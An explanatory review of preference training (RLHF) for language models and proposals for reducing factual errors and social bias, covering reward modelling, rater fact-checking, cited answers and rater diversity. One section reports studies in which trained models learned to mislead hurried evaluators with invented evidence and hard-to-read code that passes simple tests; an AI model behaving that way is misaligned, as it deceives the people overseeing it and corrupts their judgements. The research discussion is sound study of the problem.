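# Proposals for reducing factual errors and bias that remain after language models are trained on human feedback

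## How preference training works and what it left unsolved

A large language model is a program that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict which word comes next. Companies train it further to turn it into an assistant. In one stage of that training, a company pays people, called raters, to write, compare or score answers, then tunes the model to produce more of the kind of answer the raters prefer. This stage is preference training, which most researchers call reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

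Preference training made language models far more useful but left two faults in place. Tuned models still make factual errors, which means they present false statements about the world as true. When an error is plausible and the model states it with unwarranted confidence, researchers call it a hallucination. Tuned models also still show social bias, which means they systematically describe or treat people differently according to gender, race, dialect, nationality or some other group.

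Before any tuning, a language model is a base model, which only continues text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B, a large base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and an amendment about plant breeders' rights. It produced the fact but did not behave like an assistant. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe tuning as a task of selection. A model should be able to identify a misconception that half of all people hold, but it should not assert that misconception in half of its answers on the subject.

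### From comparisons to a score

Learning from comparisons entered modern machine learning through work on simulated robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the reward for training. With about an hour of human time, the simulated robot learned to do a backflip, a movement that is hard to specify with a handwritten reward.

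Five years later OpenAI applied the same recipe to written instructions in general. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from the base model GPT-3 and called the result InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

1. Raters wrote model answers, or demonstrations, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This used about 13,000 prompts.
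2. For another 33,000 prompts, raters ranked between four and nine machine-written answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number.
3. On 31,000 further prompts, with no human involved, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifted the language model towards answers with higher scores.

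In the third step, the language model is called a policy, which is a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt.

The step from rankings to numbers rests on a rule from statistics, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r_A and r_B for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When the scores are equal, raters are equally likely to choose either option. If A's score is higher by 1, they choose A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Raters also make mistakes, however large the gap, so Christiano and colleagues assumed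 a 10% chance that a person answers at random.

The rule uses only the differences between scores. A developer can add 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt without changing the predicted choices, so the scores have no natural zero and do not measure truth. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, concludes that a reward model is a proxy inferred from comparisons, and that developers should judge it by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour it produces, never by its raw score. If both answers in a pair are false, the rater's choice records which falsehood was more appealing, and the reward model cannot distinguish that choice from a preference for a true answer.

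### Reward minus a penalty

A policy that chased the score alone would go wrong quickly. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that it collapses into a degenerate distribution of answers. Rafailov and colleagues add that the reward model is accurate only for the sort of text on which it was trained, so a policy that wanders far from that text collects scores that mean little. Developers therefore subtract a charge for moving away from the starting model:

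maximise: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. The constant β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence. OpenAI used a β of 0.02. Raters gave poor marks to models it trained with no penalty and to models it trained with a β of 2.

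The best possible policy under this objective has an exact form:

new probability of an answer = original probability × exp(r/β) / Z,

where r is the answer's reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Training with the penalty thus reweights answers that the starting model might already have given. Korbak and Perez read the formula as Bayesian inference, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence, and *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) develops the same reading. An answer to which the starting model gives almost no probability needs an enormous reward to appear at all.

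The exponential also magnifies small preferences. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often and raters prefer the first 52.5% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, that is a reward gap of 0.1. At β = 0.02, the optimal policy gives the first answer e^5 (about 148) times as often as the second. A training run of limited length may not get that far, but it pushes the policy in that direction. If raters share a slight preference for a confident tone, or for one group's way of speaking, the policy can end up with a strong tendency toward it.

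Rafailov and colleagues used the same formula to shorten the pipeline with a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Solving the formula for the reward r gives β × log(new probability / original probability) plus a term that is identical for every answer to the prompt. Because the Bradley–Terry model depends only on differences between rewards, the extra term cancels, and a developer can fit the policy directly to the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO is simpler and takes less compute, but it has the same optimum, and the policy still picks up any biases in the comparisons.

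### Scoring each answer against its group

Reinforcement learning needs a baseline because the same score, say 0.7, can be better than expected on a hard question and worse than expected on an easy one. The algorithm behind InstructGPT, proximal policy optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from an additional network that learns to predict the reward and is typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which describes a mathematics model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources because it does not need this network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same question, 64 of them in that work. The algorithm scores each one, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely,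 while limiting how far a single update can move the policy and applying a KL penalty as before.

The scores can come from a reward model, as in *DeepSeekMath*, or from a verifier, a program or model that checks an answer against sources or a known solution. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which an answer scores 1 if it matches the reference solution and 0 otherwise. If 16 of 64 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. If 60 are right, a right answer counts for +0.26 and a wrong one for −3.87. If all 64 are right or all 64 are wrong, every score equals the average, so the policy learns nothing from the question.

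In the basic version, each word of an answer receives the same credit. Training therefore makes a false remark more likely if it appears in an answer that reaches the correct result. This is one reason that checking final answers does not automatically remove errors from the text around them. *DeepSeekMath* also tests a variant that scores each step of the reasoning separately.

Lambert describes current practice as a mixture of these tools, in which developers train first on demonstrations, then on preferences, and then with verifiable rewards in fields such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. In this account, the preference stage largely teaches style and subtle tastes that are hard to quantify. If so, it is unlikely to improve factual accuracy much unless raters notice and penalize errors.

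### What InstructGPT improved

InstructGPT was trained to produce answers that people prefer, and it clearly succeeded. Its largest version has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and raters preferred its answers to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full-sized GPT-3.

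Ouyang and colleagues asked raters to mark invented content in closed-domain tasks, such as summarising a supplied article, where an answer should contain only information from the source text. The share of outputs with invented content fell from 41% for GPT-3 to 21% for InstructGPT. This is an encouraging but limited result on factual error, because it measures only faithfulness to a text that the rater can check line by line. It does not cover open questions, which are harder because the rater would have to know the answer or find it.

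To test its models on open questions, OpenAI used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 short questions, many of which invite an answer based on a popular myth ("Can coughing effectively stop a heart attack?"). Human graders found small but significant gains in answers that were both true and informative, except in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, which did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Automatic grading showed a larger rise, from 25% to 69% for the largest model. The human figures deserve more weight, because in the acknowledgements OpenAI thanks two creators of TruthfulQA for pointing out that the automatic metrics overstated the gains.

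Early results on the same test suggested that telling a model to be cautious was not enough to make it hold back only when it should. OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. In the largest model trained with PPO alone, true answers rose from 76% to 94% by the automatic metric, but answers that were both true and informative fell from 75% to 59%. The released recipe also mixed ordinary pretraining text into the last step, to stop the model from losing other skills. With that recipe, the instruction lowered both figures.

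Toxicity and bias changed less. To test toxicity, OpenAI had each model continue sentences from RealToxicityPrompts and scored the results with an automatic classifier. To test bias, it used two sets of paired sentences. Winogender pairs differ in a pronoun, such as whether a mechanic called to say that "he" or "she" had completed the repair. CrowS-Pairs sentences may differ in a name, such as whether an especially hard worker is called Carl or Jerome. OpenAI computed how the model divided its probability between the two sentences and reported the entropy of that split in bits. An even split gives 1 bit, the least biased score, while 0.74 bits corresponds to a split of about 79 to 21. OpenAI ran the tests on each model with no instruction and again with an instruction to be polite, respectful and unbiased.

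| Largest models (175 billion parameters) | GPT-3, no instruction | InstructGPT, no instruction | GPT-3, "respectful" | InstructGPT, "respectful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.231 | 0.234 | 0.233 | 0.196 |
| Winogender entropy (higher is less biased) | 0.735 | 0.737 | 0.796 | 0.696 |
| CrowS-Pairs entropy (higher is less biased) | 0.410 | 0.413 | 0.362 | 0.243 |

Preference training barely changed toxicity or bias unless the prompt included an instruction to be polite. With that instruction, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 but more biased by the entropy measure. When OpenAI tried the opposite instruction, to use maximally biased and offensive language, InstructGPT's toxicity score rose to 0.400, compared with 0.285 for GPT-3. Preference training had made the model better at following instructions, including instructions to be polite.

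Bias, as measured by entropy, did not fall. But entropy measures how sure a model is of its choice, whichever way the choice goes, so a model that firmly picked the less stereotypical sentence every time would score as badly as one that always picked the stereotype. Ouyang and colleagues thought the instructed models might simply be more certain of everything.

### Whose preferences, and how many

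The preferences came from about 40 contractors, whom OpenAI hired through the freelance platform Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and about 96% of the training data was in English. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and roughly three quarters were under 35. OpenAI had selected the contractors with a screening test, based partly on how often their rankings and their flagging of sensitive text matched the researchers' judgements, with a soft cutoff at 75%.

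Even after that filter, raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. To save money, OpenAI had a single person label most comparisons. A second rater would have chosen differently on roughly a quarter of those pairs, but the data don't record that disagreement. Some of it comes from carelessness, which averages out over many examples, but some reflects real differences between people, which a reward model can't represent because it returns only one number per answer.

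OpenAI checked whether the model had merely learned the tastes of its own raters. A second group, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters. Reward models trained on four fifths of the raters predicted the choices of the remaining fifth with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. These results suggest little overfitting to individual raters, but they are weaker evidence about the wider public because the second group came from the same two suppliers as the first.

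OpenAI told the raters who labelled the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The reward model therefore learned from comparisons in which raters following these instructions could prefer a helpful answer with a mistake in it to a more accurate but less useful one. For the final evaluation of the finished model, OpenAI told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness.

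Two failures show how such choices affect a model's behaviour. When InstructGPT was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories, including that a sock helps the brain out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data held too few prompts with false premises for the model to learn to reject them. When asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed relevant factors, from the cannonball's density to its distance from the pumpkin. OpenAI partly blamed its instruction to raters to reward epistemic humility, which may have led them to favour answers that hedge and the reward model to learn that preference. A general instruction to sound humble fixes neither problem, because the first answer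 asserts too much and the second too little.

A year later, in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) sorted the method's problems into those that better practice could fix and those that would need something other than preference training. They put the choice of raters in the first class. They noted studies in which ChatGPT models became more politically slanted after preference training, and pointed to OpenAI's screening of raters for agreement with researchers as a selection effect, though they considered the exact cause unclear. In the second class they put the fact that people cannot judge difficult work well and can be misled. They cited an experiment in which raters with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries. Training on raters' approval can reward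 the errors they miss, and a confident tone makes errors easier to miss. Better tools for raters might move some of the second class into the first.

### The remedies OpenAI proposed

Ouyang and colleagues ended with a list of possible improvements that includes much of what researchers have tried since. Several of these concern the raters. OpenAI could have them look for the model's worst behaviour and add what they found to the training data, which is called adversarial data collection. Ouyang and colleagues expected this to dramatically reduce both the false-premise failures and the hedging. OpenAI could also have several people label each item to reveal disagreement. Where a text mostly affects a minority group, it could give more weight to raters from that group instead of following the average.

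Ouyang and colleagues thought one model could not satisfy everyone's preferences at once, so they suggested models that developers could condition on the preferences of particular groups. They also noted that a model tuned for one group would still affect people outside it, and that someone would have to decide which groups get a model.

Other proposals would change the feedback or the training data. A comparison carries very little information because it records which answer won but not why. Raters could instead correct an answer or write a critique of it, and either can identify the exact sentence that is false. Developers could filter toxic text out of the pretraining data so that the base model has less of it to reproduce. They could also combine preference training with methods aimed at truthfulness, such as those used for WebGPT, an OpenAI model that looks up sources on the web. OpenAI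 suggested all of these as directions to explore but tested none of them in that work.

Both problems persist in 2026, in models whose training is far more elaborate than InstructGPT's. They need different remedies because usually only factual errors can be checked against a known answer. A verifier can look up the year a treaty took effect, but not whether the mechanic in a sentence should be "he" or "she". Bias of that kind shows up only as a pattern across many answers, and people have to agree on which pattern would be fair before they can reward a model for avoiding it.

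## Giving raters the means to check facts

Raters could check most factual claims if they had enough time, a source and some knowledge of the subject, but they often have to work too quickly. One group of proposals therefore changes who the raters are, what they see and what developers ask them to mark, while keeping the training algorithm the same.

Whom to hire depends on what a rater's judgement is for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

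- **Extension.** The rater stands in for the developer and answers as the developer would. A developer who disagrees with the answer can simply overrule it.
- **Evidence.** The rater supplies information about something the developer does not decide, such as whether a statement is true or whether a community finds a word offensive.
- **Authority.** The rater belongs to a representative sample of the public and has some right to decide how the model behaves, even where no answer is correct.

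A label on a factual claim is evidence, so Coyne concludes that developers should choose raters of factual claims for their expertise. For example, a pharmacist is better placed than a representative sample of the public to judge whether a model has given the right dose of a medicine. Coyne also recommends collecting each type of judgement separately, with different raters and instructions. OpenAI did neither for InstructGPT. It screened raters partly for agreement with its own researchers, which Coyne classes as extension, and it trained the reward model on a single ranking that combined truth, helpfulness and harmlessness.

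### What raters miss

A single overall quality score gives little weight to factual accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark ten types of error in 900 texts, most written by language models, and another group score the texts for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, while factual errors lowered it much less.

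A second experiment suggests that the raters missed factual errors, rather than noticing them and not caring. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write cautiously or assertively, then compared the errors crowdworkers marked with those they found in their own careful check of 300 answers. The table gives the share of answers marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

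| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three styles in exactly the wrong order. The researchers' rates are rough, because they rest on only about 60 answers per style and the researchers knew what they were testing, but the gap for assertive answers is still too large to dismiss.

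These crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 for each pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was just over £13 an hour, which suggests that they spent about three minutes checking two answers for seven types of error. Telling raters to check facts does little if they don't have time to do it. The order of the questions also matters, and it is easy to change. When raters looked for specific errors before giving an overall score, their scores tracked almost every type of error more closely.

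If raters miss confident errors, training on their judgements could teach a model to produce more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using small models of 7 billion parameters on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. Wen and colleagues compared these verdicts with the known correct answers, for models before and after preference training.

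Training made the models more persuasive but barely more accurate. With a reward model built from human judgements of the same reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of wrong answers before the model was trained and 65% afterwards. With a reward model built from general user preferences, the figures were 47% and 70%, and for programs they were 30% and 48%. In the first set-up, evaluators ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They were no less diligent, since they used the full three minutes in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for its wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few simple tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

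The reading experiment has a serious flaw. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined its code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that it cut the passages so short that 86–88% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the reward model did not see the passage. They repeated one of the two reading set-ups with a newer base model and a prompt to reason step by step, and gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage. Training then raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They did not repeat the human study, and they still think that human feedback can create an incentive to mislead.

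Wen and colleagues' reply appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that people with little time cannot check a long article either, so a reward model without the passage imitates realistic supervision. This describes hurried raters fairly but does not address the cuts to what the policy itself could read. The original result is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training produces misleading models. The original and corrected runs together are better evidence for giving the reward model the means to check answers. The policy learned to argue when it could not find the answer and the reward model could not check it, but learned to answer correctly when both had the passage. The corrected run cannot separate the benefit of a better-informed reward model from that of a better-informed policy.

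### How much checking would be enough

Even a modest amount of checking could matter, as an invented example shows. Suppose raters compare a confident falsehood with a plain true statement, and 60% prefer the falsehood. By the Bradley–Terry rule, the falsehood's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often and β is 0.1, the optimal policy gives the falsehood e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58, times as often as the truth.

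Now suppose that raters who check the facts choose the truth 90% of the time, and that they check a share f of the comparisons. The falsehood then wins

0.6 × (1 − f) + 0.1 × f = 0.6 − 0.5f

of all comparisons. This falls below one half when f exceeds 0.2, so checking just over a fifth of the comparisons reverses the direction of training.

| Share of comparisons checked | Share won by the falsehood | Odds under the optimal policy |
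|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 58 to 1 for the falsehood |
| 10% | 55% | 7 to 1 for the falsehood |
| 20% | 50% | even |
| 30% | 45% | 7 to 1 for the truth |
| 40% | 40% | 58 to 1 for the truth |

The share of comparisons that raters have to check depends on how accurate the checks are. If raters who check choose the true answer only 70% of the time, they have to check more than a third.

Hiring more raters who do not check facts makes matters worse, because a majority improves on individual raters only if they are right more often than not. If five independent raters each have a 40% chance of preferring the truth, a majority of them prefers it only 32% of the time. If each has a 90% chance, the majority prefers it 99% of the time. This follows from Condorcet's jury theorem, which Coyne cites in discussing how to combine judgements about facts.

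The example optimistically assumes that the reward model can distinguish the true answer from the false one. In practice, the model has to score claims that no rater has seen. If its input contains nothing that separates true claims from false ones, it can learn only the style that true answers tend to have. This is a reason to include the evidence in the answer, where it is available to both the rater and the reward model.

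### Answers that come with their sources

OpenAI tried this with WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searches the web, collects quotations and writes an answer that cites them. Raters judged whether a reliable quotation or common knowledge supported each claim, and they rated how trustworthy the sources were. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues did not ask raters to research each claim themselves because the researchers considered that too difficult and subjective (*WebGPT*, 2021). The reward model received the quotations along with the answer.

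The best system wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. In 56% of comparisons, raters preferred its answers to those written by people using the same browser. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. Both figures were higher than GPT-3's. Nakano and colleagues did not directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts, because raters found subtle inventions hard to spot.

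DeepMind's GopherCite handled quotation more strictly, constraining the model's output so that every quotation matched its source word for word (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022, *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*). Raters then judged whether an answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation gave enough evidence for it. GopherCite met both standards on 80% of a set of factual questions and on 67% of a set that asked for explanations.

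On TruthfulQA, raters found 59% of GopherCite's answers plausible and supported, but only 22% true. The untuned Gopher model's answers were true 31% of the time, though they were less informative. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite replied "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it replied that they burn them, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

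Requiring a quotation makes this kind of mistake more likely. Hardly any pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, so a model that must quote something has little to support the true answer. Some true claims also have no short proof. To show that no American president was ever an AI researcher, a model would need the occupations of all of them. WebGPT partly avoids this problem by counting common knowledge as support. Its raters were also told to consider how reliable a source was, whereas GopherCite accepted whatever Google Search returned. These differences may partly explain why WebGPT did better, although the two systems also had different base models and evaluation procedures.

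The choice of raters may have hidden the problem during development. Menick and colleagues kept only raters who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of test comparisons. Those tests contained no slogans or fictional worlds, so this type of error never came up. Raters screened for agreement share the researchers' blind spots, which is a practical reason to heed Coyne's distinction between extension and evidence.

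*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese et al., 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind dialogue system that combined quoted evidence with more specific questions to raters. Raters judged separately whether an answer broke particular rules, such as a ban on financial advice. On factual questions, the evidence supported Sparrow's answer 78% of the time, but as with GopherCite, a supported answer could still be false.

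Nakano and colleagues warned that their training rewards a model for picking quotations that raters will find convincing, even when the quotations misrepresent the evidence as a whole. They also warned that citations make an answer look more authoritative, so users may rely on it too much. Both teams suggested debate as a remedy, in which a second model looks for evidence against the claim. For example, if an answer quoted one study in support, the second model could show the rater three others that failed to replicate it.

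### Marking the error and getting help to find it

A comparison between answers does not record where an answer went wrong. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), Wu, Hu and colleagues had raters mark the stretches of text that were false, irrelevant or incomplete. They trained a separate reward model for each type of error and used these models to score answers piece by piece, so training could penalize a false sentence without penalizing the true ones around it. On long answers to questions, this worked better than training on overall preferences.

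Detailed labels help only if training uses them well. WebGPT's raters also labelled individual claims as supported or unsupported, but OpenAI trained only on the final comparison. When it had the reward model predict some of the other labels too, the model became no better at predicting raters' choices. That test is a limited measure of truthfulness, because a reward model can match raters' overall preferences perfectly and still reproduce their mistakes.

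Raters must still find an error before they can mark it. OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to write critiques of computer code for raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues found that, on code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. The models also caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. In addition, the models found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless, most of it from tasks that did not involve code.

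The critics sometimes reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic caught about as many real bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer false ones, so the combination is safer. A critique is easier to check than a whole answer because it points to a particular place. But a rater who accepts a false criticism will penalize a correct answer. In the worked example, a fall in raters' accuracy from 90% to 70% raised the required share of checks from a fifth to a third. Developers therefore need to measure how often raters are right with the critic's help, as well as how many errors the critic finds. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on AI help for raters had not tested it on subtle, misleading errors, the kind raters most need help with.

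### Questions built on a falsehood

Better checking of ordinary answers will not fix errors on questions that rarely appear in the training data. InstructGPT gave an answer that assumed people should eat socks after meditating. Similarly, when WebGPT was asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish will bring success, it used an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. About 98% of WebGPT's comparisons used questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and few of those questions were designed to trick a model.

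Like Ouyang and colleagues, the WebGPT and GopherCite teams proposed adding adversarial questions but did not test the idea. Sparrow's developers had people try to make it break its rules, and those people succeeded 8% of the time. That figure covers a broad range of conduct rules, so it does not measure how often Sparrow would accept a false premise.

Questions with false premises also need suitable instructions to raters. If the rules demand a quotation for every claim, raters may prefer a foolish reply with a source to a sensible one that rejects the premise. Raters need to be free to reward a correction and able to recognize when one is needed. If a question asks about a nonexistent side effect of a real drug, recognizing the error again means hiring someone who knows the subject.

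### Cost, disagreement and fatigue

Checking takes time. Each WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes, so the 21,500 or so that OpenAI collected took around 3,600 hours, or two years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $100 an hour, specialists would cost $360,000 for the same work. A large developer can afford that, though the cost grows with each new subject and round of training. The worked example suggests that developers could save money by reserving careful checks for pairs that differ on a factual claim and using quick ratings for matters of style.

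Raters may disagree even with extra time and sources. WebGPT's raters agreed 73% of the time, about as often as InstructGPT's, although WebGPT's questions called for longer answers and the two figures are not strictly comparable. WebGPT's raters were choosing the better answer overall, so some of their disagreement concerned usefulness and clarity, which supports Coyne's advice to collect factual labels separately. If specialists check a fact and still disagree, a majority vote may present an unresolved dispute as settled. Menick and colleagues list this among the dangers of quotation, since a model can find a source for one side of almost any controversy. In such cases the accurate answer describes the dispute, and raters should be instructed to prefer it.

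Raters may also judge differently at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could shift what raters reward. If many raters work under the same conditions, they may all shift in the same direction, and checks on agreement between raters would miss the change. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give a plan for testing this hypothesis but report no measured effect. Their main concern is the emotional tone of the answers that raters reward.

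The same reasoning could apply to fact-checking. In the worked example, raters who check 30% of comparisons in the first half of a shift and 10% in the second average 20%, and the training signal in favour of the truth disappears. Developers could look for this pattern by recording when each comparison took place, how long it took and whether the rater opened the source. Outside researchers mostly cannot, because public data sets often include timestamps but do not reliably identify raters and rarely record their workload or breaks.

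## Recruiting more varied raters and keeping their disagreement

A rater with enough time can look up the right dose of a medicine, but many of the judgements that shape social bias can't be looked up. People who have an accent, for example, may disagree with people who don't about whether a joke about it is affectionate or demeaning. One explanation for why bias survives preference training is that a narrow range of people make these judgements and developers then average them, so the model learns the preferences of the largest group of raters.

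Rater pools are often narrow. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many preference judgements come from very few raters, some of whom work for the developer itself. A large pool can be narrow too. In one volunteer project with more than 13,000 contributors, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26.

The proposed remedy is for developers to recruit different people and combine their ratings differently. Developers can do either without the other, but changing only who is recruited may achieve little.

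### How averaging removes a minority's answer

Suppose raters compare two replies to someone who is grieving. Reply A is secular and reply B refers to faith. In this invented example, 70% of raters belong to a group that prefers A nine times in ten, and 30% belong to a group that prefers B nine times in ten. The pooled preference for A is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66.

If reply A wins 66% of the votes and reply B wins 34%, the Bradley–Terry rule makes A's reward higher by ln(0.66/0.34) = 0.663. If the starting model gives the two replies equally often and β, the weight of the KL penalty, is 0.1, the optimal policy gives A about 760 times as often as B (e^(0.663/0.1)), so B almost disappears.

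The reward model has recorded the split correctly, but training then loses it by raising the odds to the power 1/β, here the tenth power. A β of 1 would preserve the 66/34 split exactly but would also keep the model much closer to its starting point on everything else. The table shows the effect of changing only the mix of raters.

| Raters from the group that prefers A | Pooled preference for A | Odds of A under the optimal policy |
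|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 3.8 million to 1 |
| 70% | 66% | 760 to 1 |
| 60% | 58% | 25 to 1 |
| 55% | 54% | 5 to 1 |
| 50% | 50% | even |

If the second group makes up 30% of the population but only 10% of the raters, a developer can make the pool representative by tripling the group's share, but users will still see B only about once in 760 replies.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model trained on pooled comparisons learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. Their lower bound on the resulting mismatch with a group's preferences is larger when the group is smaller or its preferences are more distinctive. In one of their tests, most of the simulated raters of film reviews wanted positive text and a minority wanted concise text. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not make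 them concise.

### Who rates

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to 21 language models for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants described themselves in a survey and wrote how they thought an AI should behave. They then had up to six conversations, some on any topic they liked and others on their values or a controversial subject. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant rated every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

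The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One small Llama model fell seven places when Kirk and colleagues counted only participants in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places among those in Africa. To simulate a developer's choice of raters, the researchers drew groups from the American participants, let each group pick its favourite model, and measured how much other people liked that model. Smaller groups tended to pick worse models, and groups made up only of men picked worse ones than mixed groups of the same size. All-white groups picked models that scored better than mixed groups' choices on average across the whole sample but worse among participants who were not white, which a developer who checks only the average would miss.

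All PRISM participants spoke English, and the sample still leans towards white, Western and educated people. Kirk and colleagues compared finished models and did not train any, so their results show that preferences differ, but not how much those differences affect a model during training.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity, stereotypical bias and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotyped than women did. Black raters found them 44% more emotionally aware than white raters did, and conservatives found them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. These percentages come from a regression on ordered categories, so they are best read as changes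 in odds.

Ali and colleagues then used DPO to train seven models, of 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and the gap between models trained on white and Black raters' feedback was similar.

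GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, did the scoring. The scores show that different raters produce different models, but not which model is better, because they depend on how GPT-4o-mini judges emotional awareness. Black raters had seen more emotional awareness in the original answers than white raters had. A model trained on Black raters' ratings may score lower only because GPT-4o-mini's standard is closer to that of the white raters.

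### What raters have to choose from

Varied raters are of little use if the answers they compare are all alike. For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. To answer everyday questions, participants chose between responses that the researchers had written to reflect different values. Some responses were traditional and others secular, while some stressed security and others self-expression. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, nearly all their answers were secular and self-expressive, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

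Developers usually generate the answers for raters by sampling a model several times. Zhang and colleagues found that a set of four such answers contained a traditional one only 15% of the time. When they asked a model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. Models tuned to express a particular value beat the original model only about half the time when trained on ordinary sets of answers, but roughly 70–90% of the time when trained on the varied sets. A judge based on GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and scored the results, so the experiment did not measure whether people liked the outcome.

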